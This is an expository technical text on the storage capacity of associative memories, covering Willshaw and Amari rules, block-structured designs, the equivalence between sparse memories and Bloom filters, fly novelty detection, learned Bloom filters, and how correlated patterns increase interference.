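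Repeating the recall step can help or hurt, depending on the threshold. For example, a half-full memory of 1,000 units might return the right 10 units and one false one. If those 11 become the next cue and the threshold stays at 10, a unit needs connections to only 10 of the 11 to become active, so about five more false units join. With 16 units active and the same threshold, more than 200 others become active on the next step. Gripon and colleagues proved that active units never switch off if the threshold is fixed and no higher than the number of units in an incomplete cue. Recall therefore always settles, though not necessarily on the right pattern.

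A threshold that adjusts at each step performed better in their simulations. One version activates only the highest-scoring units, about as many as a pattern should have. But the network may never settle. In a five-unit example from the same paper, a network that activates only the units with the top score alternates forever between one active unit and four.

### How far finite networks fall short

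Networks of realistic size store well below the limit of 0.69 bits per weight. Suppose recall may produce at most 0.05 false units on average, so that at least 95% of patterns are recalled exactly. By the simple formula, a network of 1,000 units with k = 10 then holds about 5,200 patterns, or 0.40 bits per weight. A network a thousand times larger, with k = 20, holds about 1.5 billion patterns, or 0.50 bits per weight, which closes only about a third of the gap to the limit.

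Dubreuil and colleagues explain why capacity approaches its theoretical limit so slowly as networks grow. The corrections shrink as ln(ln N)/ln N, which is still about 0.19 for a million units. Their most-quoted finite-size result, that networks of 10,000 to a million units reach only 20% to 40% of the limit, comes from a related memory that also switches weights off, not from the plain Willshaw rule. Much of the shortfall came from variation in the number of active units per pattern. At 10,000 units, giving every pattern the same number roughly doubled the capacity. A false unit more easily matches a pattern with fewer active units than average, and this is also true under the Willshaw rule.

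Sommer and Palm studied a memory with 2,000 units on each side, 15,000 stored pairs and 10 active units per pattern. Although only about 30% of its weights were set, interference from other patterns made recall unreliable when cues contained errors, so they judged the high theoretical capacity to be of little practical use. They addressed this by using the weight matrix twice before applying the threshold, which greatly widened the range of damaged cues that the memory could handle.

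Slow convergence also occurs with rules other than Willshaw's. Feng and Brunel (2021), in *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories*, studied a rule that sums positive and negative contributions from each pattern and then rounds every weight to one of two values. For extremely sparse patterns, its capacity approaches the best that any matrix of two-valued weights could achieve, but with 1% of units active, it reaches only about a third of that. The rounding reduces capacity only a little, since for very sparse patterns the unrounded weights hold only 1.57 times as many patterns.

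### Counting shared activity and dividing units into blocks

In Amari's version of the sparse memory, each weight counts the stored patterns that activate both of its units, whereas a Willshaw weight records only whether any did. The counts retain more information, but they also add crosstalk. For example, with a threshold of 10, an unrelated unit connected to 8 of the 10 cue units scores 8 under the Willshaw rule and stays off. If two of those connections have a count of 2 and the rest have a count of 1, the unit scores 10 under Amari's rule and becomes active. At the same threshold, every false unit in a Willshaw memory is also a false unit in Amari's, but Amari's can have others.

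Gripon and colleagues proved that Amari's memory has a capacity of the same order as Willshaw's, (N/log N)². With ln N active units per pattern and α(N/log N)² stored patterns, a given pattern is stable for α up to at least 0.135 and unstable for α above 0.459. Amari's counts do allow a pattern to be deleted by subtraction, as in the outer-product memory. A Willshaw memory cannot do this, because a weight of 1 does not show how many patterns depend on it.

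The Gripon–Berrou design keeps the one-bit weights but restricts the patterns. It divides the units into blocks, and each pattern activates exactly one unit per block. With 2,048 units in 8 blocks of 256, a pattern carries 64 bits, compared with about 73 for an unrestricted choice of 8 units. Two units in different blocks are active together with probability 1/256², or f², so the weights between blocks fill at the same rate as before.

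Dividing the units into blocks helps at recall. Since each block has only one correct unit, the memory can compare the units within a block and keep the highest scorer. It can also let each block contribute at most one point to a unit's score, so that several false units in the same block do not inflate it. If recall starts with every unit switched on in the blocks that the cue leaves blank, each step can only remove units, so the process is certain to settle.

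Gripon and colleagues compared the three designs in networks of 2,048 units, running 100,000 trials for each data point. Each cue lacked 4 of its pattern's 8 active units. The block design made the fewest errors, followed by the Willshaw memory and then Amari's. The order was the same whether recall used fixed thresholds, adjustable thresholds or an exhaustive search for matching patterns. Their proofs suggest that all three designs greatly outperform Hopfield's network mainly because their patterns are sparse, since capacity is of the same order with or without blocks and counts.

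### Higher-order sparse memories

A memory can also combine sparse patterns with higher-order interactions. In *On Associative Neural Networks for Sparse Patterns with Large Capacities*, Löwe and Vermet (2026) extend the Willshaw rule so that each weight joins n units and becomes 1 once all n have been active in the same stored pattern. If each unit is active with probability f, a random pattern activates a given group of n units with probability f^n, so it takes on the order of 1/f^n patterns to set a fixed share of the weights to 1. With about log N active units per pattern, that number is on the order of N^n/(log N)^n.

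They prove that a memory can store a number of patterns of this order for any fixed n, under both the Willshaw and the Amari rule. The capacity is the familiar (N/log N)² at n = 2 and (N/log N)³ at n = 3, whereas a dense memory with n = 3 holds about N² patterns.

The result for blocks covers many small blocks of c units each, where c is about the logarithm of the number of blocks. The proved number of patterns is of order c^n, which is tiny by comparison. These patterns are much less sparse, with one unit in every c active, so 1/f^n equals c^n.

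If n grows in proportion to log N, the number of patterns the memory can hold grows faster than any power of N. Löwe and Vermet compare this capacity with the number of possible patterns that have about log N active units. When n is a fraction κ of log N, the capacity is roughly that number of possible patterns raised to the power κ.

As with dense memories, the extra patterns require extra weights, whose number grows as N^n. A pattern with log N active units carries only about (log N)² bits, so if capacity scales as proved, the information per weight falls as the network grows, whereas for n = 2 it stays constant.

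All these theorems concern whether one given pattern is stable when the memory starts from an intact cue. Löwe and Vermet do not claim that all the stored patterns are stable at once, and they do not analyse whether the memory can repair a damaged cue.

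## Reading a sparse memory as a Bloom filter

Given an intact cue, a Willshaw memory never misses a unit of the stored pattern, but it may add false ones. Bloom filters, which programmers use to check whether an item belongs to a set, have the same one-sided error. Burton Bloom introduced them in 1970, a year after Willshaw and colleagues published their memory. The weights into any one unit of a Willshaw memory form a Bloom filter.

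### How a Bloom filter works

A Bloom filter is a row of b bits, all 0 at first, and h hash functions. Each hash function converts an item, such as a web address, into a position in the row. It always gives the same position for the same item but scatters different items as if at random. To store an item, the filter sets the bits at its h positions to 1. To test an item, it checks the bits at its h positions and returns "yes" only if all of them are 1.

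Dasgupta, Sheehan and colleagues (2018), in *A neural data structure for novelty detection*, give an example with wines and three hash functions. Storing "zinfandel" sets bits 1, 8 and 12, and storing "pinot noir" sets bits 3, 6 and 14. The positions of "chardonnay" are 1, 3 and 6, so the filter returns "yes" for it too, although it was never stored. The filter cannot produce a false negative, because no later item changes a 1 back to 0. Rae, Bartunov and Lillicrap (2019), in *Meta-Learning Neural Bloom Filters*, note that Google's Bigtable database uses these filters to avoid unnecessary disk lookups. A false positive there causes one unnecessary lookup, while a false negative would hide data that exists.

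Storing n items sets hn positions, some of them more than once. Each of these leaves a given bit alone with probability 1 − 1/b, so the share of bits that are still 0 is about e^(−hn/b). The fill fraction is therefore p = 1 − e^(−hn/b). A new item passes the test if all h of its bits happen to be 1, which gives the standard formula, found for example in *Secure and scalable deduplication of horizontally partitioned health data*:

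false-positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−hn/b))^h

Adding hash functions makes the test stricter but also fills the row faster. With 1,000 bits and 100 items, the false-positive rate is 1.7% for three hash functions, 0.8% for seven and 2.3% for fifteen. The rate is lowest when h = (b/n) ln 2, which leaves about half of the bits set. With h written in terms of p, the logarithm of the false-positive rate is −(b/n)·ln(p)·ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.5, where the product of the two logarithms is largest. The same product determined the information per weight in a Willshaw memory.

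At this best setting, a filter with false-positive rate ε needs 1.44·log₂(1/ε) bits per item, or 9.6 bits for a rate of 1%. Rae and colleagues compare this with the theoretical minimum for random items, which is log₂(1/ε), or 6.6 bits. A Bloom filter is therefore about 69% as space-efficient as an ideal structure.

### One filter for each unit

The N weights into a single unit of a Willshaw memory, say unit 7, form a Bloom filter that stores only the patterns containing unit 7. Storing such a pattern sets the weights from its k active units to 1, so those units serve as its hash positions. Storing any other pattern doesn't change these weights.

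Recall queries this filter with the cue. Unit 7 becomes active if its weights from all k units in the cue are 1, and its activation is a false positive if it doesn't belong to the stored pattern. The same cue queries the filters of all N units at once, and the recalled pattern consists of the units whose filters return "yes".

A random pattern includes unit 7 with probability k/N, so M stored patterns put about n = Mk/N items in its filter. With b = N and h = k, the exponent hn/b becomes Mk²/N², and the filter's formulas turn into the memory's own:

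p = 1 − e^(−Mk²/N²), with a false-positive rate of p^k

Half of the weights are 1 when Mk²/N² = ln 2, which is also where the Willshaw memory stores the most information.

| Bloom filter | Weights into one unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| b bits | N weights | 1,000 |
| h positions per item | k active units per pattern | 10 |
| n items | Mk/N patterns that include the unit | 77 |

Applying the formula directly to the previous section's memory of 7,700 patterns gives a fill fraction of 0.54 and about two false units per recall, twice the earlier figure. The excess comes from counting the self-connection. Each of the 77 patterns in unit 7's filter sets the weight from unit 7 to itself and only nine other weights. A false unit is by definition absent from the cue, so the test never uses its self-connection. Excluding that connection leaves 9 positions per pattern and 999 bits, which gives a fill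 fraction p of 0.50. The false-positive rate is then 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024, so the 990 candidates produce about one false unit per recall, as before.

The comparison also explains two earlier results. At one false unit per recall, the 1,000-unit memory held more patterns when they were sparser. Each filter, however, holds the most patterns when it is half full, with 53 at k = 3, 77 at k = 10 and 54 at k = 30. Very sparse patterns raise the total because each one takes up space in fewer filters.

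The extra errors caused by busy units arise because some filters hold more items than others. In the example, most filters hold between about 60 and 95 items. A filter with 95 items has a false-positive rate of 0.4%, four times the rate of a filter with 77.

The limit of 0.69 bits per weight is also the Bloom filter's efficiency. To keep false units to about one per recall, each unit's filter needs a false-positive rate of about 1/N. An ideal structure would use log₂ N bits per item for this, and the Bloom filter uses 1.44 times as many, so its efficiency is 1/1.44 ≈ 0.69. However, the N filters are completely distinct only in a memory that links keys to separate values.

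### What an overfull memory loses

A Bloom filter whose bits are all 1 answers "yes" for every item, stored or not, so its answers carry no information. An overloaded Willshaw memory fails in the same way. It keeps every stored pattern but gradually loses the ability to reject patterns it never stored.

The memory can also appear to contain whole patterns that nobody stored. Suppose it stores {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 3, 6}. Together, these set every weight among units 1, 2 and 3, so {1, 2, 3} also looks stored. Gritsenko and colleagues note that in associative memories generally, a stable pattern need not be a stored one.

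Sacramento and Wichert (2012), in *Binary Willshaw learning yields high synaptic capacity for long-term familiarity memory*, studied how well the whole matrix can tell stored patterns from new ones. Their test accepts a pattern if all the weights among its active units are 1. This makes the matrix one large Bloom filter, with M items and k(k − 1)/2 positions for each, one per pair of active units. The test never rejects a stored pattern. If the weights are independent, it accepts a random new one with probability p^(k(k−1)/2). For 1,000 units and 10 active units per pattern, the exponent is 45:

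| Patterns stored | Fill fraction p | False units per recall | New patterns wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,700 | 0.50 | 1 | 3 in 100 trillion |
| 20,000 | 0.84 | 163 | 0.03% |
| 40,000 | 0.97 | 750 | 29% |

Recognition therefore still works with far more stored patterns than recall can handle. At 20,000 patterns, the memory still distinguishes stored random patterns from new ones almost perfectly. Recalling a false unit requires only 10 weights to be 1 by chance, while recognizing a false pattern requires 45.

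Recognition also needs much less information from the memory than recall does. Sacramento and Wichert point out that a familiarity test returns at most one bit per stored pattern, whereas recall in this example returns 78 bits. If 1% of new patterns may be wrongly accepted as familiar, their approximation gives a maximum of about 0.04 patterns per weight, or 40,000 for a million weights, with roughly five active units per pattern. They also found that the information per weight falls to zero in very large networks unless the number of active units per pattern stays fixed and very small.

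### Queries that resemble a stored item

A sparse memory behaves differently from a Bloom filter when a query is similar to a stored item. Hash functions are designed to remove similarity, so changing one letter of a web address gives it an unrelated set of positions. In a neural code, similar inputs usually share many positions because they activate many of the same units.

Suppose a memory has stored a pattern that includes unit 7, and a new query shares s of its k active units with that pattern. The stored pattern has already set the weights from the s shared units to unit 7. Only the other k − s weights have to be 1 by chance, so unit 7's filter accepts the query with probability of about p^(k−s). For the whole matrix, the pairs among the shared units are already set, and chance has to supply the rest. With k = 10 and p = 0.5, the false acceptance rates are:

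| Shared units s | Filter of one unit | Whole matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 35 trillion |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 34 billion |
| 7 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 17 million |
| 9 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 512 |

A Bloom filter with ordinary hash functions and the same settings would accept 1 in 1,024 new items, however much they resembled the stored ones. The average false-positive rate for random queries thus says little about a neural memory whose inputs are similar to one another. (Similarity among the stored patterns themselves causes further errors, because it also changes which weights are set.)

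Keeping similar inputs close lets a memory treat a slightly damaged cue as the stored pattern, which it can do only if the two share most of their active units. A conventional Bloom filter, by contrast, looks up unrelated positions when given a misspelled name and almost always returns "no".

### From yes-or-no answers to whole patterns

An associative memory has to produce a whole item from part of it, whereas a Bloom filter only tests items that the user already has. In principle, a filter could recover the item by testing every possible completion of the cue and keeping those that pass. But in a network of 1,000 units, a cue containing 5 of a pattern's 10 active units has about 8 trillion possible completions.

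A Willshaw memory avoids this search because each of its bits depends on only two units. If the weight between units 3 and 8 is still 0, no stored pattern contains both, so a cue that includes unit 3 rules out unit 8. An ordinary Bloom filter cannot rule out part of an item this way, because its hash functions need the complete item to compute any bit position.

One round of Willshaw recall applies these constraints only between the cue and the other units. In the example with 5,000 stored patterns, a cue containing half of a pattern leaves about six false units among the candidates. Checking the connections among the candidates can identify these errors, because the five missing true units are all connected to one another, while a given false unit has only a 0.6% chance of being connected to all five.

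Sterne built an associative memory from a Bloom filter. According to Rae and colleagues, the 2012 design replaces the filter's hash functions with randomly wired OR and AND gates, and the number of gates and the size of the memory control the false-positive rate. A Willshaw weight corresponds to a two-input AND gate, since a pattern sets the weight only if both of the units it connects are active. Sterne's dissertation, *Distributed associative memory*, describes recall as statistical inference over the set of items in the filter. No single component has enough information to recover a stored pattern, but the components can recover it together by exchanging information.

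The dissertation reports that with this kind of inference, performance degrades gradually as the memory is overloaded. Many definitions of capacity assume a sudden failure, like the collapse of a Hopfield network at a load of 0.138, so Sterne had to propose a new one. The abruptness of that collapse therefore depends partly on how a memory retrieves its patterns. (Sterne also developed a version that forgets old patterns.)

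### Sparse codes and adjustable filters

Bloom filters also arise in hyperdimensional computing, which represents each symbol by a long random vector called its codeword. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) shows that if the codewords are sparse and binary, a set of symbols can be stored as a single vector with a 1 wherever any of their codewords has a 1. This vector is essentially a Bloom filter. For n symbols, the best density of 1s in each codeword is (ln 2)/n, which is the same condition as h = (b/n) ln 2.

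Thomas and colleagues also analyse dense codewords of +1s and −1s, which the system adds together. To test whether a symbol is stored, the system takes the inner product of its codeword with the sum, and the other stored symbols contribute crosstalk. A vector length proportional to n is enough to keep the crosstalk small for one given set of n symbols, but guaranteeing correct answers for every set of that size takes a length proportional to n².

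A conventional Bloom filter works badly if it receives many more items than its designer expected, because its number of hash functions is fixed. *Autoscaling Bloom Filter* (Kleyko, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) proposes a filter that adapts without being rebuilt. Each position counts how many items use it, much as a weight in Amari's memory counts patterns. When queried, the filter treats a position as 1 only if its count exceeds a threshold, and it accepts an item if enough of its positions are 1. Raising the count threshold leaves fewer 1s in a crowded row, but the filter then misses some stored items.

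The demonstration stored 500 items in a filter of 10,000 positions, using 100 hash functions, which was deliberately too many. An ordinary filter wrongly accepted 52% of new items. The adjusted filter, which ignored positions with counts of four or less, accepted only 4% and still recognised 98% of the stored items. This was a large improvement, but by the standard formula, a filter with the right number of hash functions, 14, would have accepted fewer than 0.01% of new items.

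When Kleyko and colleagues kept adding items, the ordinary filter accepted nearly everything once it held about 1,000 items. At 5,000 items, the autoscaling filter accepted about 60% of items that had never been added. A filter that had the best number of hash functions at every stage accepted about 40%, but it had to be rebuilt 23 times.

### Novelty detection in the fruit fly

Dasgupta and colleagues argue that the fruit fly uses a variant of a Bloom filter to detect new smells. Signals from 50 types of smell receptor reach about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, each of which combines inputs from about six types. Inhibition then silences all but the most active 5%, which leaves a sparse code for the smell. About 350 of the Kenyon cells connect to an output neuron called MBON-α′3, whose activity signals novelty.

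The strengths of those 350 connections are the filter's bits, with the usual values reversed. All of them start strong, and a smell weakens the connections from the roughly 20 Kenyon cells it activates. When the same smell returns, the output neuron receives little input and hardly responds. A new smell activates other cells, whose connections are still strong, and produces a large response.

The output neuron adds up its inputs, so it gives a graded response rather than the "yes" or "no" of a standard filter. In the simplest version of the model, this response is the fraction of active connections that no earlier smell has weakened. If a new smell shares 7 of its 10 active cells with the only earlier one, the novelty score is 0.3. The overlap that makes a Willshaw memory accept similar queries by mistake is used here to measure similarity.

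To test the model, Dasgupta and colleagues used recordings from an earlier experiment in which flies smelled one odour repeatedly and then another. The predicted overlap between the sets of Kenyon cells activated by the two odours had a correlation of −0.94 with the recorded response to the second odour. This evidence is limited because there were few odour pairs and the Kenyon cell activity was simulated from receptor data. The distance between the receptor responses alone had a correlation of 0.91 with the same recorded response, so the recordings do little to distinguish the filter model from the simpler rule that less similar smells provoke a larger response.

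They also tested the design on other data, measuring how well each filter's score tracked the distance from a new item to the nearest stored one. On a set of image features, the correlation was 0.54 for the fly's filter, 0.35 for an earlier distance-sensitive filter and 0.00 for a standard Bloom filter, whose hash functions remove all information about distance. In the fly, unused connections also regain strength, which stops the filter from filling up and lets old smells become novel again.

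### Filters in trained networks

Some networks use Bloom filters as components. The WiSARD classifier stores binary patterns in lookup tables instead of adjusting numerical weights. It splits each input into groups of bits, and each class has one table per group that records which bit combinations appeared in training. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a table for a group of 64 bits would need 2^64 entries. A later version, Bloom WiSARD, replaces each table with a Bloom filter, which saves memory but can wrongly report that a combination appeared in training.

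Rae and colleagues instead trained a Neural Bloom Filter, which replaces random hash functions with a network that learns where in a memory matrix to store each item. Storing an item adds a learned vector to the chosen locations. A second network reads those locations and estimates whether the item was stored. The system is trained on many sets so that it can then store a new one in a single pass. A small conventional Bloom filter holds any stored items that the network misses, which keeps false negatives at zero.

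On a task modelled on a database, with 5,000 text strings per set, the learned memory and its backup together needed 1,500 bits for a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 47,900 for a Bloom filter. At 0.1%, they needed 24,500 bits, compared with 72,200. These savings depend on structure in the data. Every set was a continuous stretch of an alphabetical list of 2.5 million strings, so anyone with the list could specify a set exactly by giving its starting point, which takes about 21 bits. The figures also exclude the space taken by the network itself, which Rae and colleagues expect many filters to share. From tests with images, they concluded that a Bloom filter works best when the data has no structure. The Bloom filter was also much faster on an ordinary processor, taking 0.02 milliseconds to store and test an item, compared with 5 milliseconds for the learned memory.

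A toy experiment from 2026 suggests that gradient descent can produce something like a Bloom filter without anyone designing the network to work that way. The network had one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Its input was a weighted sum of the vectors for a few tokens, the basic units of text in a language model. It was trained to give those tokens equal probability and all others zero, even though the vocabulary had many more tokens than the vectors had dimensions.

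After training, the input weights fell into two clearly separate groups of values, giving each token a sparse binary code that worked like a set of hash positions. The hidden layer summed these codes and kept an approximate record of which positions the input tokens used. The output layer gave the highest scores to tokens whose positions were all in that record. Occasionally one of these tokens was not in the input, and it received about the same probability as the correct ones. Tokens with one position missing sometimes received a smaller probability, so the trained network was less strict than a true Bloom filter.

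This network stores the codes in its weights and the set in its activity, so the filter starts empty with each new input. The experiment's author calls the explanation incomplete because it does not account for how evenly the network divides probability among the correct tokens. The author also cautions that the toy network gives no direct information about larger models, and that no evidence shows large language models use Bloom filters.

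## Why similar patterns interfere more than unrelated ones

The capacities calculated so far apply to random patterns, whose small chance overlaps partly cancel. Real data contain related patterns, such as two photographs of the same street, which stay similar however large the memory is. Their overlaps tend to push recall in the same direction, so a memory that can easily store a thousand unrelated patterns can fail on a hundred similar ones.

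### Separating the cost of number from the cost of similarity

Zhang and colleagues derived a law that separates interference due to the number of stored patterns from interference due to their similarity, for key–value pairs stored by the outer-product rule. The memory first converts each key into a list of R numbers, called features. The conversion is random, but the inner product of two feature lists approximates K, a chosen measure of similarity between the original keys. K serves as the overlap. A larger R makes the approximation more accurate but also makes the weight matrix bigger.

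When the cue is the stored key q₁, the output is

v₁ + K̂₂v₂ + K̂₃v₃ + …

where K̂₂ is the inner product of the cue's features with those of key 2, and so on. Suppose the values are orthogonal and have length 1. The wanted value then contributes 1 to the squared length of the output, and every other value contributes the square of its K̂. The cosine of the angle between the output and v₁ is therefore exactly 1/√(1 + K̂₂² + K̂₃² + …).

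Each K̂ is the true similarity K plus a random error. The error averages 0 and has a variance of about 1/R, so K̂² averages about K² + 1/R. Adding this up over the M − 1 other keys gives the law:

cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + (M − 1)/R + K₂² + K₃² + …)

The term (M − 1)/R gives the interference due to the number of stored patterns and corresponds to the load M/N in a dense memory. Interference due to similarity between patterns is given by the sum of squared similarities, which does not contain R.

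The table applies the law to 1,000 items when every other key has the same similarity K to the cue:

| Similarity K | Cosine with 10,000 features | Cosine with unlimited features | Features needed for a cosine of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.954 | 1 | 9,200 |
| 0.01 | 0.913 | 0.954 | 123,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.527 | 0.535 | no number is enough |

When the similarity between two keys is only 0.05, 999 such keys together produce more crosstalk than signal. At K = 0.01, reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes 13 times as many features as it would with unrelated keys.

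The law assumes that the cue is an exact copy of a stored key, so it does not cover damaged cues. It also assumes that most similarities are weak and that the values are unrelated to one another.

Correlated values can make recall better or worse. In the earlier two-key example with c = 0.5, orthogonal values give a cosine of 0.89. If the two values have an overlap of 0.5, the cosine rises to 0.94, because part of the crosstalk points toward the correct value. But in the example with 1,000 items, K = 0.05 and unlimited features, giving every pair of values an overlap of 0.05 lowers the cosine from 0.535 to 0.30. The small component that all the values share adds up across the memory and dominates the output.

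Similar values help only when they belong to similar keys. Zhang and colleagues explain this by calculating the ideal output that unlimited features would give. If a is the inner product of this ideal output with the wanted value and b is the ideal output's squared length, the cosine is about a/√(b + (M − 1)/R).

### Tests on image representations

Trained image networks supply realistic keys because they turn each picture into a list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. Zhang and colleagues made keys from 4,096 CIFAR-100 pictures, using the 2,048 numbers that the ResNet50 network produces for each. Each key's squared similarities added up to 1.66 on average, which limited the average cosine to 0.65 no matter how many features the memory had. Subtracting the average representation from every key (see the next section) cut the sum to 0.05 and raised the limit to 0.98.

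Over 72 combinations of network, preprocessing, similarity measure and memory size, the law's average error was 0.004, compared with 0.29 without the similarity term. Results were similar for two newer networks, DINOv2 and CLIP, with errors of 0.001 with the term and 0.32 without it. The law has no fitted constants, but using it requires the measured similarities of the stored keys. Knowing only how many items a dataset has, or how long each representation is, would not be enough.

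The law can also estimate how large a memory needs to be. To reach a cosine of 0.95, unrelated keys need about 9.3 features per item. Unprocessed ResNet50 keys need 10.5 for CIFAR-10 pictures and 30.6 for STL-10 pictures. In 38 such cases, the predicted size differed from the measured one by 1.5% on average.

A test with medical scans kept the number of stored items fixed and varied how similar they were. The memory held 120 image slices, either one from each of 120 patients or five nearby slices from each of 24. The best possible cosine was 0.02 to 0.10 lower with the nearby slices in all eight combinations of body region, scan type and network. That set also came from fewer patients, so the test does not isolate the effect of using nearby slices.

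To test correlated values, the researchers took keys from one network and values from another network's representation of the same picture. The law that assumes unrelated values was off by 0.11 on average, while the version that includes value similarity was off by 0.004. In the tests that paired DINOv2 with CLIP, shuffling the values among the keys lowered the best possible cosine in all 24 conditions. Shuffling left the values just as similar to one another, but similar keys no longer had similar values.

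The amount of interference also depends on how the memory measures similarity. With a measure that falls off more quickly with distance, the sum for the same ResNet50 keys was 0.006 instead of 1.66. That measure would probably also treat a slightly damaged cue as unrelated to its own key, but the tests used only exact cues, so they didn't check this.

### A shared bias in dense patterns

In an autoassociative memory, each pattern is both key and value, so similar keys always have similar values. Crosstalk from the part the patterns share therefore grows in proportion to the number of patterns.

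Suppose each unit in a dense pattern is +1 with probability (1 + a)/2 and −1 otherwise, so its mean activity is a instead of 0. Two such patterns have an average overlap of a². When the network is in one stored pattern, every other stored pattern pushes each unit towards the value that unit has in the other pattern, with a strength equal to the overlap. That value averages a, so the average push is a² × a = a³, and M patterns together push every unit towards +1 with a strength of about M·a³.

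This push helps the units that should be +1 and opposes those that should be −1. The signal has strength 1, so the push cancels it in the −1 units when M reaches 1/a³. This limit does not depend on the number of units.

At a = 0.2, 60% of the units are +1, and two patterns overlap by only 0.04 on average, hardly more than the typical chance overlap of 0.03 between unbiased patterns of 1,000 units. But chance overlaps vary in sign, while these all favour +1, so the limit is just 125 patterns.

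Errors start well before that, because some units happen to be +1 in more of the stored patterns than others. The signal-to-noise calculation gives these shares of −1 units that flip on the first update:

| Patterns stored | 1,000 units | 1 million units |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 1% |
| 100 | 34% | 30% |
| 125 | about half | about half |

A network of a million units could store 138,000 unbiased patterns. With this slight bias, it fails at about the same number of patterns as a network of a thousand units. Every unit that flips to +1 also raises the network's mean activity, which strengthens the push on the remaining −1 units.

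This loss is surprising because the biased patterns contain almost as much information as unbiased ones. A unit with a 60% chance of being +1 still carries 0.97 bits. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024), a review, points out that correlated patterns carry less unique information, so a network could in principle store more of them. The Hebbian rule cannot take advantage of this because it assumes the patterns are uncorrelated. The limit of 125 comes from the storage rule, and subtracting the mean activity before storage removes the shared push.

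Capacity therefore depends on the particular patterns a network receives. Sarup and Seok (2017), in *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks*, distinguish constructive crosstalk, which supports a unit's correct value, from destructive crosstalk, which opposes it. Their method keeps a running estimate of the destructive crosstalk for every stored pattern at every unit, and stops storage when any estimate reaches 1. With unbiased, uncorrelated patterns, it stopped at 93% to 97% of the number of patterns the network could recall perfectly, while the standard formula N/(4 ln N) gave a little over half that number.

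### Sparse patterns that use the same units

Sparse patterns interfere more when their active units all come from a limited group. In the earlier Willshaw memory of 1,000 units with 10 active in each pattern, two patterns share 0.1 active units on average. If the active units of every pattern come from the same 300 units, the average rises to 0.33, which is still a small overlap.

The 300 units form only 44,850 pairs, compared with 499,500 in the whole network. Each pattern still sets the weights of 45 pairs to 1, so half of the usable weights are 1 after about 690 patterns instead of 7,700.

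| Patterns stored | Fill fraction among the 300 units | False units, shared 300 | False units, all 1,000 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 690 | 0.50 | 0.3 | almost none |
| 830 | 0.57 | 1 | almost none |
| 2,000 | 0.87 | about 70 | almost none |

If we allow an average of one false unit per recall, restricting the patterns lowers the capacity from 7,700 patterns to about 830. Each restricted pattern also carries less information, about 60 bits instead of 78, so the memory holds roughly 50,000 bits instead of 600,000.

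The fill fraction of the whole matrix does not predict these errors. With 2,000 restricted patterns, only 8% of all the weights are 1, a level at which random patterns would cause almost no errors. But here those weights are concentrated in the part of the matrix that the cues test, and the other 700 units contribute nothing. Adding more units would not help unless the patterns used them.

### Correlation between patterns and within a pattern

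In both examples, the patterns resemble one another. The units within a single pattern can also be correlated, even if different patterns are unrelated. In a black-and-white picture, for example, a black pixel usually has black neighbours.

Löwe (1998), in *On the Storage Capacity of Hopfield Models with Correlated Patterns*, analysed correlations within and between dense patterns. In the within-pattern model, each unit matches its left-hand neighbour with probability p, and separate patterns are independent. In the between-pattern model, each unit keeps its value from one pattern to the next with probability p, much as most pixels do between frames of a film. Both models produce ordinary random patterns when p = 0.5.

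For correlation within patterns, Löwe proved that a large network can recall a given pattern exactly as long as M stays below N/(γ ln N), where

γ = (p² + (1 − p)²)/(p(1 − p))

At p = 0.5, γ is 2, which gives the familiar N/(2 ln N). γ rises to 9.1 at p = 0.9, so the guaranteed number of patterns falls to less than a quarter of that.

Correlation within patterns increases interference because it makes chance overlaps between them larger. When two patterns have long runs, they agree or disagree in long stretches, which leaves fewer independent comparisons to average over. At p = 0.9, the typical squared overlap is 4.6 times its size for uncorrelated patterns, so 1,000 units provide only as much averaging as about 220 independent ones.

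Allowing a few wrong bits does not avoid the loss. De Marzo and Iannelli (2022), in *Effect of spatial correlations on Hopfield Neural Network and Dense Associative Memories*, used patterns from a one-dimensional Ising model, a chain of units in which neighbours tend to agree. They extended the signal-to-noise calculation to these patterns and set its one free constant so that it gave the known limit for uncorrelated ones. Simulations with 250 to 2,000 units supported the resulting formula. For 1,000 units, the two results give:

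| Chance that neighbours agree | Löwe's bound for exact recall | De Marzo and Iannelli's limit with a few wrong bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72 | 138 |
| 0.75 | 43 | 86 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 33 |

The limit still grows in proportion to N, so a larger network solves this problem, but not the problem of a shared bias. De Marzo and Iannelli found a similar loss in memories with higher-order interactions, where the number of patterns they can store still grows with the same power of N.

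Correlation between stored patterns can lower the capacity of a network with Hebbian weights. This seems paradoxical, because correlated patterns contain less information and should be easier to store. One proposed explanation is that the weight matrix also becomes less complex and so can store less. However, the effect depends on the storage rule. Monasson (1993), in *Storage of spatially correlated patterns in autoassociative memories*, considered the best possible weights instead of Hebbian ones. The calculation predicted that weak correlation within patterns increases capacity, and simulations found the same for strong correlation.

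Löwe describes two opposing views among earlier researchers on how correlation between patterns affects capacity. Some thought correlation could only increase capacity, because it lowers the information content. Others thought a Hopfield network could not store a growing number of correlated patterns at all, because their crosstalk does not average out. The shared-bias example supports the second view, since every stored pattern adds the same push. But in Löwe's film-like model, patterns further apart in the sequence resemble each other less. Patterns d steps apart have an average overlap of (2p − 1)^d, so only the nearest few contribute much systematic crosstalk, however long the sequence is.

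For this model, Löwe gives γ = 16p(1 − p)(p² + (1 − p)²), which falls as the correlation gets stronger. With 1,000 units, the bound for exact recall would rise from 72 patterns at p = 0.5 to 123 at p = 0.9.

A check with three successive patterns contradicts this increase. At p = 0.9, neighbouring patterns have an overlap of 0.8, and about 1% of the units in the middle pattern differ from both neighbours. At those units, each neighbour contributes −0.8 against the middle pattern's own signal of 1. The total is −0.6, so the units flip. Adding more units does not help, because about 1% of them will always differ from both neighbours. The plain outer-product rule therefore fails to store the middle pattern exactly, even with only three patterns. Sarup and Seok also say that simulations show capacity falling as correlation increases, although the formula they quote from Löwe implies the opposite.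 Löwe's own bounds for recall with a few errors do fall as either kind of correlation increases.

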